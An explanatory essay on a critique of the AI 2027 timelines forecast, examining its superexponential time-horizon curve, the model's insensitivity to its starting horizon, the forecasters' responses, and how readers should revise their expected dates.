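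The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months. They gave about the same to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, the time needed for n doublings is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months. titotal rearranged the formula to give the horizon after t months:

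horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^−6.58

| Months after the start | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 hour | 1.1 hours |
| 18 | 4 hours | 7 hours |
| 27 | 16 hours | 104 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | About 9,900 hours, or five working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The second formula stops giving meaningful values after 45 months. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, he got a complex number. He accepted that a curve can be a good approximation for a while and useless later, and that the model stops using this one once the horizon passes the threshold. But he objected that such an odd curve needs good evidence, and that there was little for this one.

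The curve also makes METR's measurements almost irrelevant. One reader of *AI 2027* changed the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The lower start adds about 36 doublings. If each took 4.5 months, they would delay reaching a horizon of a month and a half by more than 13 years. On the superexponential curve they delay it by 15 months, because the later doublings take almost no time.

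This is a clear case of undercutting. If a model gives an early date whether AI systems can manage 15 minutes of work or 15 billionths of a second, the early date is hardly evidence of anything. The date comes from the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time, and the original version included no uncertainty in that figure.

titotal also went through the authors' reasons for expecting the curve to bend upwards. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. He pointed out that this would make past progress look faster than it was, so if it proves anything it counts against an early date. Lifland agreed to remove that argument. Another was that METR had found a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024–2025, against 7 months since 2019. This rests on few data points, and it could equally well show a temporary spurt or a change to a faster but steady rate. The authors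 also suggested that going from a week of work to a year takes few extra skills. titotal doubted it, because an amateur can do a week's job by following tutorials but a year's job needs real experience, though he told readers not to take his word for this.

He described himself as "certainly no expert" on AI, but that matters little for the main objection. It is about algebra and 300 lines of public code, which a physicist who builds computer models is well qualified to judge. The forecasters probably knew more about whether long tasks demand new skills, so a reader had good reason to trust their opinion over his on that question.

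The forecasters conceded a good deal. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it, and said he would make several changes to the write-up. He had already released an updated model on 8 June that included uncertainty about the 10%, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Lifland still disagreed with him about method, and defended the model as imperfect but the least bad one available. He also argued that publishing the model let others see and criticize its reasoning, as titotal had done.

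Other readers sided partly with each. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique highly. Its author had distrusted the superexponential curve when he tried the simulation himself, and had set its probability to about zero, so he had no reason to change his dates when titotal discredited the curve. Lifland had much more to reconsider, because he gave this model more weight than any other in forming his overall view.

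It is less obvious whether everyone else should have moved to later dates or only become less certain. Nothing in the main objection shows that AI will progress slowly. Growth could still speed up, for instance because AI systems help with AI research, and a reader who replaces the 10% with zero has only swapped one unsupported number for another. The better response is to try a range of values. These are the times the formula gives for reaching a horizon of a month and a half, leaving out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research:

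| Each doubling takes | Months needed |
|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 20 |
| 10% less time | 29 |
| The same time | 45 |
| 10% more time | 72 |

Suppose a reader still thinks 10% is the best guess but considers zero and 20% equally reasonable alternatives. The middle estimate stays at 29 months, but the faster case is only 9 months earlier, while the slower case is 16 months later. The average therefore moves later, even though the reader has learned nothing about how fast AI will improve.

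The same happens to the probability of any particular near date. Suppose a reader gave a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a 15% chance before seeing the model and 30% afterwards. If it is 70% likely that the objections leave the model worthless as evidence, the new credence is:

0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 30% = 19.5%, or about 20%

The ten percentage points have to go to dates after 2027, or to the possibility that superhuman coders never arrive. In mid-2025, only two and a half years remained in which the forecast could come true, with no limit on the years afterwards. Greater uncertainty about a date that close nearly always means a later date on average. It doesn't justify confidence that superhuman coders are decades away, which would need separate evidence.

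Nobody can score the forecast until the end of 2027, and the evidence since April 2025 is not very decisive. After 18 months, the exponential curve gives a horizon of 4 hours and the superexponential curve gives 7, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. Comparing the story with the news has the same problem, because most of the story's early events would happen on either curve. By the 27th month, in the middle of 2027, the curves differ by a factor of more than six.

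Readers who treated the critique as a refutation of *AI 2027* mistakenly rejected a conclusion because one argument for it was bad. The critique covered only the timelines appendix, as titotal said. But it was just as hasty to dismiss the critique because every model has flaws, since anyone who had taken an early date from that curve had very little left to support it.
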